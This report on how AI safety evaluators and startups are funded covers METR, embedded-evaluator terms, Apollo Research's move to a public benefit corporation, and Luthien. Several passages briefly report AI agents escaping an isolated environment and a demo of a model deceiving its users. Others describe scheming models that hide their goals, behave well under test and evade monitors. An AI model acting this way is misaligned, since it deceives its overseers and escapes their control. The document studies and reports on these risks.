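Nothing in these accounts connects the accidents to Irregular's investors. A nonprofit could make the same mistake. In the Hugging Face attack, a separate and more serious incident, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its evaluations. This is also weak evidence about funding, because Irregular's main business is asking models to attack things, while METR tests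 many other abilities. METR had its own security problems in 2026, when attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Irregular's commercial position may have affected how the public learned about the accidents. Irregular told Meta what had happened, and Meta announced it. A contractor generally can't publish its clients' problems without their permission, and Irregular has not disclosed what its contracts allow. METR also has confidentiality agreements, but publishing reports is a large part of its purpose.

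### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On August 26, METR published a report on the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' analyses often missed important details or were wrong and overconfident. Mother Jones called the investigation "not exactly a complete study."

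METR had raised tens of millions of dollars that year, but more donations would not have solved its main problem, which was that OpenAI decided how long the team could stay. The investigators could at least publish what they found and explain the limits of their work. As of October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no fees, but those incidents happened in the test environments of an evaluator that does.

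### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that called for them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

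Publication was one of the hardest points to settle. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published on September 22, including time to fix problems before an evaluator reports them. In October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about anything a company withheld.

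Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't block METR's findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR may publicly disagree with a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic took out.

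These terms are better than the ones METR had for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff test internal models and see private evidence about the risk of agents acting against their developers. When METR released the report, it explained that each company had decided which of its private evidence could appear, but that none had editorial control. METR said the missing information was not important to its conclusions, except in cases it noted.

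| Evaluator and company | Who controls publication |
|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | METR writes the report, and each company approves the use of its private evidence |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
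| Irregular and its customers | Undisclosed |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is on the lowest of three tiers of evaluators Anthropic is creating. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom afterward. Evaluators on the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval.

OpenAI's terms, announced in November, are more restrictive. METR will run two assessments there, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Apollo Research, now a public benefit corporation, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses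 to confirm something, Apollo can say so, as thezvi notes.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In the weeks before these agreements, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

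### Who should pay?

The pledges could create more demand than existing evaluators can meet. If each of the six companies that signed the accord hosted a team of six, they would need 36 evaluators. METR lists 25 technical staff. At the $220,000 a year per person used in earlier examples, the teams would cost about $7.9 million a year, excluding computing costs. Donors could pay that even if METR's salaries are much higher, but finding enough people with the right skills may be harder.

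Anthropic has not settled on one way to fund evaluations. It will directly pay Accenture, a consulting company, for an assessment by its AI business, Faculty, while nonprofits in Anthropic's pilot programs would use their own money. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for instance by taking no funding from it and owning none of its shares. Accenture does not seem to meet that standard, so Anthropic may intend to apply it only to some evaluators.

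Accenture has another conflict of interest because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and a harsh assessment could hurt sales that benefit both companies. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Irregular might have trouble meeting that condition if it wanted to publish independent assessments of its customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had named Irregular as an embedded evaluator by late November. It could still benefit from the pledges, because developers will need more security testing no matter who writes the public reports.

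The case for charging developers is partly about fairness, since AI companies create the risks and earn the revenue while charities pay to check their work. Donations may also be too unpredictable to fund testing that has to continue for years. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation needs "a viable business model."

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. National banks in the United States pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't dismiss an examiner for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, with an outside body choosing the evaluators and setting their access. Evaluators would no longer need to please a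 particular customer, and METR wouldn't have to raise donations to examine some of the world's richest companies. For now the accord is voluntary, and Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

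## Apollo Research: from grants to a seed round

Apollo Research started on grants in 2023 and became a public benefit corporation with venture investors in January 2026. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, once warned Goodfire's founder that selling a product could gradually pull a safety organization away from its purpose, but two years later he decided the risk was worth taking.

Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while hiding this from the people who oversee it. A scheming model might behave well in tests and badly afterward, so ordinary testing could miss the problem.

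### Launch under a fiscal sponsor

Hobbhahn and his co-founders launched Apollo in May 2023 with one team designing tests of whether models deceive people and another working on interpretability. *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023) explains that the founders wanted to combine the two eventually, because they expected sufficiently capable models to fool any test based only on behavior.

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was Apollo's fiscal sponsor. The founders planned to leave after 6 to 12 months but stayed for almost 32. They had enough money to begin but were $1.4 million short for the first year, and thought they could use another $7 million to $10 million in total. They were also paying less than competitive salaries.

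Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, covered the first funding gap within weeks. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, about $135,000 more than the shortfall. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, which Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research — General Support* dates to May 2024. The two grants came to $3.7 million, about half of the lowest total the founders had said they could use.

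Apollo also received money from the AI Safety Fund for monitors that detect scheming in AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, but does not give the amount Apollo received.

The founders said from the start that they might form a company. One reader of the launch announcement asked why they had chosen to be a nonprofit when testing AI models would probably become very lucrative. The founders answered that they hadn't decided. Their choice would depend on how much donors would give and on whether they could find a product that both made money and increased safety. They suggested auditing, red-teaming and interpretability tools.

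In 2023, Apollo was not enthusiastic about forming a company. It wrote that donors or governments would ideally pay for everything, and that trying to maximize profit from audits would create "obvious perverse incentives." It promised that if it did form a company, the company would have no legal duty to maximize profit and would take money only from investors who shared Apollo's goals.

Apollo soon produced results that mattered to AI developers and governments. For the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, its researchers built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it was working for. Its interpretability team had also published three papers by Apollo's first anniversary, according to Apollo Research (2024). According to Apollo Research's *About*, its staff tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and published what they call the first evidence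 that leading models can scheme when their instructions and surroundings encourage it.

Some of this work brought in fees. Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates for a fair market price, whereas METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn money for their work, as they do in more established industries. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investment from a company it tests or expects to test. Under this policy, OpenAI could pay Apollo for an evaluation but couldn't buy shares in it the way Anthropic did in Goodfire. Apollo hasn't disclosed how much it has earned from fees.

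### The conversion

Apollo Research (2026) announced on January 20 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its leaders said demand for their research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would find it hard to meet that demand at scale. They also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help create it.

In 2023, Apollo Research gave two possible reasons for becoming a company: a lack of donations or finding a suitable product. It did not later say that donors had turned it down. The product seems to have mattered more, since grants for AI safety were about to become much easier to find.

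The new company needed the research and software that Apollo had produced as a nonprofit. A charity generally can't give away valuable property to a private company, because donors gave money for a public purpose and the gift would instead benefit the company's shareholders. Apollo's leaders hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price.

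The outside valuation mattered because the same people had an interest in both sides of the sale. If the price was too low, Apollo's past donors in effect gave its new investors a discount. Apollo disclosed neither the price nor the name of the valuation firm, so outsiders can't check whether the price was fair. Much of Apollo's research was already public, which may have reduced what the company had to pay.

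The nonprofit kept its remaining funds. Apollo's leaders had not settled the nonprofit's future in detail, but they said it would spend the money on its existing mission, for example on developing the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, and policy on losing control of AI. The company works on the same subjects. The overlap isn't improper in itself, but it would be useful to know whether the nonprofit will fund Apollo's own researchers or other people.

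Apollo set up a separate team to build products. Its leaders promised to keep expanding research and said donors would continue to pay for some of it, along with part of the governance work. This division lets a donor support policy research without directly paying for a sales team. But the money isn't completely separate, because a grant that covers salaries the company would otherwise have paid leaves it more to spend on its product.

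Apollo's leaders said they had always told philanthropic foundations that a conversion might happen. The 2023 announcement supports this, and Coefficient Giving's staff could have read it before they made their first grant.

### The seed investors

The venture firm 50Y led the seed round. The other investors were:

- Juniper Ventures
- Macroscopic Ventures
- Common Metal
- SAIF, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund
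- Ocean Investment
- Progress Fund
- Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson, who invested as individuals

Apollo's leaders said these investors understood and supported the mission. At least two of them have a clear connection to AI safety. SAIF exists to invest in safety startups, and Macroscopic is also one of the field's larger grantmakers.

Apollo has not disclosed the size of the round, the company's valuation, or the share that investors bought. Its leaders said only that the round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company wanted to take. Apollo's leaders could therefore choose among investors, which makes the promise to select sympathetic ones easier to keep.

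The median seed round of $4.1 million would fund all of Apollo for about six months. Apollo listed 36 staff members on its website in July 2026, and at the $220,000 a year per person used in earlier examples, they would cost about $7.9 million a year. Unless its round was unusually large, Apollo still needs donors. It said it raised the money for its product work, so it presumably relies on fees and donations for much of its other work.

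### Mission seats

Apollo reserved two board seats for "mission directors," who are independent of both the company and its funders. Their mandate lets them put the mission first, while the other directors of a public benefit corporation must balance it against shareholders' interests.

The mission directors hold the third and sixth seats. The board had three seats at the time of the conversion, so one member was a mission director. If the board grows to four or five, it will still have only one, with a quarter or a fifth of the votes. If it grows to six, it will have two.

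The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. He is therefore probably less likely than most directors to stay quiet to protect Apollo's business.

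A mission director can question a decision, argue against it and vote no without having to show that doing so benefits shareholders. Suppose a large customer asks Apollo to turn Watcher, its monitoring product, into a tool for making coding agents more productive. Kokotajlo could oppose the deal simply because it would take engineers away from safety work, but the other two directors could outvote him.

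Apollo's announcement mentions no veto for mission directors over a sale of the company, a change to its charter or the end of a research program. It also doesn't explain who can appoint or remove them, which matters because directors have much less power if the founders or investors can easily replace them. Apollo's leaders said they were still working on further safeguards.

Even a director with a veto couldn't make investors buy shares in the next round, and a company that can't raise money may have to cut research whatever its board prefers. Still, unlike Conjecture's one-person board, Apollo's arrangement gives someone outside the company a formal right to object.

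### The case for "AGI safety products"

Hobbhahn published a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026), alongside the announcement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but Hobbhahn uses the term for AI that can automate safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He is less sure that his argument applies to far more capable AI.

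An AGI safety product is a tool that makes AGI meaningfully safer and earns a profit. He thinks companies could build these products for evaluation, red-teaming, interpretability, computer security, and the monitoring and control of AI agents. He counts Goodfire and Irregular among the companies already building them.

His main premise is that lessons from today's customers will transfer to much more capable systems. This requires two things to be true.

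First, future systems have to resemble current ones. Hobbhahn expects the first AI that can automate AI research to be a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He thinks it will be trained on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. He also expects breakthroughs in memory and continual learning, but thinks they will leave the basic design in place. If he is right, a company that has built good testing software can adapt it instead of starting again. He says that anyone who thinks AGI safety mainly needs new theory should reject his argument.

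Second, customers' problems have to resemble the dangerous ones. Businesses want to stop AI agents from leaking private data, while safety researchers worry about an agent inside an AI company that secretly works against its developers. Hobbhahn admits that such problems often have little in common, but he sees overlap where both need the same method. For example, a well-calibrated monitor can be adapted to look for a new kind of failure, and access controls limit what an intruder, a dishonest employee or a misaligned AI system can reach.

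Monitoring is his preferred example, and it shows both the argument's appeal and its weakness. If a company built a monitor that raises an alarm when a coding agent copies a password into a public file, its engineers could use much of the same software to look for an agent that is hiding sabotage in its code. Thousands of customers would also give them far more data on real failures than they could collect in a laboratory.

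But a scheming agent tries to avoid the monitor, unlike an agent that leaks a password by accident. Customers will mostly report accidents, so their feedback will make the monitor better at catching those. The feedback might even give people too much confidence in a tool that a capable schemer could evade.

Apollo Research's own *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the transfer will be easy. It predicts that aligning future models will be much harder than aligning current ones. It also warns that models will get better at recognizing when people are watching, and that their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. In his essay, Hobbhahn expects agents to keep acting through things people can read, such as computer code, even if their reasoning becomes unreadable. A monitor could still examine those actions, but it would lose the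 reasoning, one of its most useful clues.

Hobbhahn admits that nobody has yet verified in practice that the transfer works for monitoring. The premise seems reasonable for software and data collection but is much less certain for catching deliberate deception, the problem Apollo most wants to solve.

#### Why he thinks a company is needed

Hobbhahn's other arguments are mostly about money and scale. He compares safety research to solar power, which first needed scientific advances from universities and later companies to manufacture panels cheaply. He thinks that in parts of AI safety, customer feedback is now at least as useful as traditional research.

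He also expects a large market. Computer security is worth 5 to 10 percent of the information technology market, and he thinks AI safety could take a similar share of a much larger AI economy. He acknowledges that the share could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy. It could also be lower for outside companies if AI developers include most safety tools in their own products.

Automated safety research may need a lot of computing power. Hobbhahn estimated that an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on it in 2026 or 2027, and he guessed that venture investors would usually provide such sums faster than donors. That argument has weakened since January, because Coefficient Giving has shown with Resolution that a donor can commit even more within weeks.

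Hobbhahn argues that people who care about safety should build safety products even if the products are profitable enough to attract ordinary companies. He thinks those companies might arrive years too late, since somebody has to create the market first, and would struggle to hire people who understand the risks. Some dangers could also be catastrophic the first time they appear, so a company that only responds to customers' complaints would learn about them too late. This last reason is probably his best for wanting safety researchers to run such companies, but it also means that customers' feedback can't be a complete guide to what they should build.

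### Getting "pulled sideways"

Hobbhahn uses "pulled sideways" for what happens when a company starts with good intentions but keeps giving up safety progress for short-term profit. He gives three examples:

- An organization sells safety evaluations to AI developers. The developers also want tests of how capable their models are, along with practice environments for training them, and will pay more for those.
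- An organization builds safety monitors. Customers can also use them to analyze and improve what their AI systems can do, and this earns more, so the company puts more of its effort there.
- An organization makes safety tools for the leading AI developers. There are too few of these customers, so it starts making different products for ordinary businesses, with no clear reason to think the work will help with more capable AI.

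Apollo is exposed to all three. It tests models for AI developers and builds monitors, and in January it planned to start with companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. Unlike in the third example, Hobbhahn has explained why he thinks the work will transfer, though he may be wrong.

Hobbhahn also worries that he might fool himself, because almost every decision to put profit first comes with an argument that it will help safety in the long run. A company that sells training environments can say the income will pay for more safety research, and one that monitors ordinary software errors can say it is learning to build better monitors. He thinks such arguments are sometimes true but that it is very hard to tell when. His essay offers no test, and Apollo's closest thing to an independent check may be its mission director.

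He thinks some work should stay out of companies. Theoretical research has no clear business case, so a company doing it would face constant pressure to switch to something else. He names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center as organizations that probably should not seek profit. Timaeus's early work would fit the same description.

He thinks most AI governance work also belongs in nonprofits, or in small teams within larger organizations that don't require them to make money. Apollo chose the second option. For safety research that could earn a modest income but never grow enough to interest investors, he suggests a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a money-losing division of a bigger organization.

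For researchers who don't yet know which group they belong to, he proposes six months of funding that would turn into shares if they formed a company or become a donation if they formed a nonprofit.

### Replies to the essay

The most direct challenge came from a LessWrong user, hyperion-1, who thought Hobbhahn was too worried about getting the first product right, since successful startups often change direction at least once. A company could start with whatever sells and, a year later, use its extra money and larger team to build a product that does more for safety.

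Many good companies have grown this way, and Hobbhahn's approach makes a founder's job harder, because a new company must meet a safety test as well as find something people will buy. But hyperion-1's plan depends on the company coming back to safety later. By then it would have customers to support and employees who joined to work on the first product, and investors might prefer to expand what already sells. The plan is also very close to the reasoning Hobbhahn warned about. Conjecture sold a transcription app but never grew large enough to show whether its founders would have kept such a promise.

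A reader who was also considering building monitors raised a different problem. Businesses may hesitate to use AI agents because they are unreliable. If a "safety monitor" removes that obstacle, it could mainly make AI more profitable and speed up its development. The reader suggested asking whether an AI company that cared only about money would build the same product.

Someone evidently from Apollo conceded in a reply that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful, but argued that they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since hundreds of people at AI companies already worked on that full time. Apollo had considered the problem in depth before choosing to build monitors and thought the benefits far outweighed the risk.

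The reader then pointed out that higher profits would also help developers pay for their next models. That's a fair objection, but one monitoring company probably makes little difference to an industry that already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. How much the monitors improve safety matters more. The reader thought the monitors could help by collecting realistic examples of misaligned behavior for other researchers to study. But the examples might contain customers' private code, and the person replying did not say how Apollo would share them.

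Another commenter welcomed the effect on profits. If safety work makes AI more valuable to customers, companies have a reason to invest in it even if no one forces them to. This applies to reliability and control, but not to safety measures that only slow a product down.

Hyperion-1 also asked why Apollo had become a PBC. The directors of an ordinary company can usually justify an expensive decision as good for the business in the long run, and some investors might prefer the ordinary form. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, answered that no investor had cared about this when Fulcrum raised its seed round as a PBC, and believed the same was true of Theorem Labs. Two companies are a small sample, but Apollo's oversubscribed round also suggests that the PBC form doesn't put investors off.

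### Research and product since the conversion

By May 2026 Apollo had organized its work into three areas.

| Area | Main work in 2026 | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming research | Studying how training produces scheming, and testing frontier models | Some donations, and fees for evaluations |
| Monitoring | Research on monitors, and building Watcher | The seed round and an AI Safety Fund grant; income from Watcher is undisclosed |
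| Governance | Policy on loss of control, AI that companies use internally, and automated AI research | Partly donations |

Watcher monitors AI coding agents for the businesses that use them, blocking some harmful actions and recording others for study. The monitoring area has a research team and a product team that are meant to help each other. Researchers design monitors, the product team deploys them, and both learn from what goes wrong.

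Apollo's list of 36 named staff doesn't show how many work on the product. Twenty-seven have the title "member of technical staff," which covers researchers and engineers. Four work on governance, and the other five are the chief executive and people in operations and finance.

The published work leans toward research. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists seven pieces from 2026. Two, from January and February, are about the product, and five, from May to October, are about research. For one of the research pieces, researchers tested 16 language models as monitors. Each model read records of coding agents' work and scored the severity of any problem from 1 to 10, across three datasets and five kinds of failure. The results could improve Watcher, but other developers can use them too.

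Counting publications probably understates the product work, because engineers mostly produce software. In January, Apollo Research had only a basic version of its monitoring system and was looking for partners with large collections of agent records. In *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, a December page, Apollo Research claims that Watcher now monitors trillions of tokens a month for fast-growing AI companies and multinationals. If accurate, the claim suggests rapid growth, but it doesn't show how many customers Watcher has or how much they pay.

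Apollo's scheming research has moved further from anything a typical business would buy. Its researchers used to concentrate on testing current models, but they now prioritize finding out whether future models will have misaligned goals by default and whether training can remove those goals. In December they published a method for studying why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. Given this shift, Apollo probably doesn't choose its research only to increase sales.

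Apollo no longer has a dedicated team for interpretability, one of its two original research areas. Its leaders did not mention interpretability as a priority when they announced the conversion, so the change probably happened before the investors arrived. The evidence since the seed round therefore gives little support to the idea that investors have changed the research agenda, but they have had less than a year to do so, and Apollo has not yet announced a second round.

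Apollo's public work also still focuses on the original risk. Hobbhahn's account of appearing before the same subcommittee as Kokotajlo, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), is about scheming. Apollo opened an office in San Francisco, where it planned to have more than ten people by the end of the year. It also planned a Washington office to work with the US government, a role with little obvious connection to selling Watcher.

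#### Testing companies that may be customers or rivals

Apollo's product could complicate its work as an evaluator. In 2026 its researchers attacked two systems that decide what coding agents may do, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's system and worked with the company to fix them. Apollo then decided to focus on evaluations from inside AI companies instead of testing monitors from outside.

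Both systems do part of what Watcher does. If developers include good monitoring with their agents, fewer businesses will need to buy it from Apollo, so Apollo has a commercial reason to find their monitors inadequate. It might also want to sell Watcher to those developers, which would be a reason to judge their monitors leniently. There is no public evidence that either incentive has affected its findings.

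Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules bar it from accepting investments or separate grants from companies it evaluates, and bar staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. The rules don't cover product sales, but if OpenAI became a major Watcher customer, Apollo would fall short of the stricter standard in the evaluators' open letter, which rules out other significant business with companies being evaluated. Apollo could avoid the problem by refusing to sell to companies it evaluates, but they are some of the most natural buyers for a product aimed first at frontier AI.

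### An earlier conversion: Ought and Elicit

Ought, another nonprofit that began on donations, made a similar change in 2023. Its researchers studied how to break difficult questions into small steps so that people could check an AI system's reasoning, not just its final answer. They developed Elicit, an AI research assistant, and spun it out as a PBC with a $9 million seed round. 50Y, then called Fifty Years, led that round too.

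Elicit's stated mission was to scale up good reasoning. The team hoped that a useful research assistant would show how to build advanced AI whose work people could inspect, and that better reasoning would help society make decisions about AI. Elicit now mainly sells software that helps scientists and companies find research papers, extract data from them and write systematic reviews.

This work is useful and still includes checking an AI system's claims against their sources, but most of Elicit's customers want to review scientific evidence faster, not to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Ought had already built the product and attracted users before the seed round, in which investors gave the business money to grow. Apollo likewise chose monitoring before it announced its investors. But Watcher deals directly with AI agents that misbehave, so growing sales would take Apollo less far from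 its original purpose.

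## Luthien and the funders between charity and venture capital

Luthien had two people and an early product when it became a company, whereas Apollo and Ought had established teams and published research. Jai Dhyani, a machine learning engineer who had worked at Meta, founded Luthien as a Seattle nonprofit in January 2025. Scott Wofford, who had spent nearly a decade at Amazon, joined as co-founder that March. About a year later they turned Luthien into a PBC, and by the summer of 2026 Dhyani was running a donation-funded project again.

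Luthien works on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is working against the people who use it. The founders wanted to try control methods on everyday problems, such as coding assistants that occasionally misbehave, to learn what would help with catastrophic risks later. Luthien's free, open-source software sits between a coding agent and the model behind it, records their exchanges and enforces the user's rules.

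### A year of small donations

Luthien's first substantial money was a one-time $150,000 seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, meant to get Luthien started and attract other donors. In March 2025, Luthien reported about $160,000 in total. Dhyani thought another $5,000 in donations would make him reasonably confident about hiring a second full-time person.

Dhyani soon became more cautious. After working through a year of budgets, he wrote in *Luthien*, his fundraising page on Manifund, that one extra hire would cost $100,000 and four would cost $500,000. A new employee would take several months to become useful, and Dhyani didn't want to run out of money before the team had something users could try.

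Luthien was also waiting for the US tax authorities to recognize it as a charity. Dhyani asked Manifund to act as fiscal sponsor so that Luthien could apply to SFF in the meantime, and Manifund agreed for 5 percent of any grant. SFF then told him he could apply while Luthien's status was pending. A later version of the page, hosted by Manifund, also lists a $30,000 advance from SFF.

The largest later donation was $125,000, which came through Manifund around autumn 2025 from a donor not named in its transaction record. The record lists $170,470 for Luthien altogether, so the nonprofit raised about $350,000 if none of this money overlaps with the two grants. That would pay two people for less than ten months at the $220,000 a year each used in earlier examples. It would last about two years at $80,000 each, the minimum Dhyani later sought for his next project, before computing costs.

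### Why the founders formed a company

In early 2026, Luthien joined the second batch of Seldon Lab, a startup accelerator in San Francisco. An accelerator gives a group of new companies a few months of advice and introductions, and usually ends with the companies trying to raise money. The program ran from January to April and required participants to be for-profit companies.

The fullest account of the conversion is an undated post on a preview copy of Luthien's website. Luthien gave three other reasons there: grants moved more slowly than the market it wanted to influence, businesses were adopting coding agents quickly, and the tax authorities still hadn't decided on its charitable status.

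The tax delay alone was a weak reason to convert, because a fiscal sponsor charging 5 percent would have cost about $17,500 on everything Luthien had raised. The program's requirement was harder to avoid, and the founders had reason to want the program because they wanted to ship a product quickly.

Luthien's founders said they had contacted everyone who supported the nonprofit and handled each donor's money "on a case-by-case basis." They didn't say how much went back to donors, stayed with the nonprofit or went to the company. Apollo gave a more informative account, though Luthien had far less money to explain.

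The founders also said they had no intellectual property to transfer, because they had assigned their work directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. This explanation doesn't account for the year of work that donors had funded at the nonprofit. But Luthien publishes its software under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it without paying. The new company could have used the published code even if the nonprofit owned it, so an outside valuation like Apollo's would have made less sense.

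Giving the software away makes the business harder, though. Manifund suggests that founders ask who benefits from their work and whether any of them can pay. Programmers and their employers benefit from Luthien's software and can pay, but they need a reason to when the code is free. Some open-source companies charge for installation, hosting or support. Luthien offers setup calls and trials, but its product page lists no prices.

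### Dhyani's return to donations

Dhyani, who had been chief executive, stopped working on the software, Luthien Proxy, within months of the conversion. In comments on Luthien's *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, he described an earlier post as "a post-mortem for my work on Luthien Proxy." The company continues under Wofford, who may develop the software further or try other approaches to AI safety. Dhyani thought some of Wofford's ideas were promising and said he might help with them.

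Dhyani's new project, Separatrix, studies how to make AI systems more likely to cooperate with people. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* proposes testing models without deceiving them, for example by telling a model that a scenario is hypothetical. He hopes that AI systems trained on future text will learn from his team's record that the team can be trusted. The work has no obvious customer, and the project operates under a Seattle nonprofit.

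Separatrix began with about $30,000 left over from Luthien. By late 2026 it had received about $205,000 more through Manifund, including one donation of $150,000. Nearly all of this money arrived within about two months. Dhyani wanted at least $160,000 a year for himself and one colleague, and salaries were to make up more than 90 percent of spending. On that budget the new donations would last about 14 months.

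Luthien blamed slow grants for its conversion, but its founder, Dhyani, later raised more for Separatrix in two months than Luthien had received through Manifund in its first year. By then, donors had more to give and Dhyani had a longer track record. He says his experience at Luthien motivated much of the new research, so his return to donations doesn't show that the company failed or that investors pushed him out.

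### Accelerators and mission-driven funds

Seldon Lab is one of several organizations that try to turn safety researchers into founders. Hobbhahn's essay on safety products mentions three others: Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations; 5050, a program in which the venture firm 50Y helps scientists and engineers start companies; and def/acc, a program for defensive technology at the startup investor Entrepreneur First. He describes them as close to a system that lets people explore an idea before choosing a legal form. Luthien, by contrast, had to become a company before it could take part in Seldon Lab.

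Other mission-driven investors simply buy shares. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the accelerator Y Combinator, founded one of them, SAIF, which is unusually open about its standard terms.

| Funder | Safety organizations backed | Amount | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldon Lab | Luthien | Not stated in Luthien's account | Not stated in Luthien's account |
| 50Y | Elicit and Apollo | Led Elicit's $9 million round; Apollo amount undisclosed | Undisclosed |
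| Juniper Ventures | Apollo | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Apollo | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| SAIF | Apollo, Lucid Computing and others | $100,000 standard offer; Apollo amount undisclosed | At least 1% under the standard offer, before the next round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Luthien, as a nonprofit | $150,000 | None |

SAIF's portfolio reflects a broad definition of safety. Ralston describes three of its companies in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Lucid Computing uses cryptography to prove where an AI model is running, the AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from attacks. The fund has also invested in companies working on biological threats, identity checks and data center security.

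Lucid's technology could help governments enforce an agreement about where companies may run powerful AI. Chimera's product is useful, but a small business would want it even if nobody worried about catastrophic risk. If a company that began by studying scheming moved into ordinary security, it might end up far from its original agenda and still suit SAIF.

Ralston says that people who invest in safety startups "are chasing returns," and he thinks this is how safety work will grow beyond what donors can support. But he doubts that purely commercial companies can deal with some of the worst dangers, including misaligned systems and governments that use AI surveillance to stay in power permanently. He wants public investment and international cooperation for those.

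#### Safety work at Y Combinator

Founders can also join an ordinary accelerator. Lukas Petersson took Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, through Y Combinator straight after college. He recalls in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that the company's first idea failed. Three weeks after changing direction, it had revenue, which made raising money easy.

The founders still had no definite product, but they had found a customer they liked and could build things for, largely through introductions from people in AI safety. They met their second big customer through Y Combinator's network. Petersson also found that other safety startups shared information more freely than competitors usually do, because they wanted the same outcome.

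Some of Y Combinator's advice fits safety companies poorly. It tells founders to make something people want, but it is hard to learn what protection people want against dangers that mostly haven't arrived. It also says that 100 passionate users are better than a million indifferent ones. Petersson points out that this assumes a company can later find many more customers like the first 100. His customers were mostly researchers, and there aren't many researchers with large budgets. He recommends charging them more, since they have few other suppliers.

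That may sustain a small company, but it probably won't produce the growth a venture fund needs. If 100 customers each paid $100,000 a year, the company would have $10 million in annual revenue, but there might not be another 100 customers to sell to.

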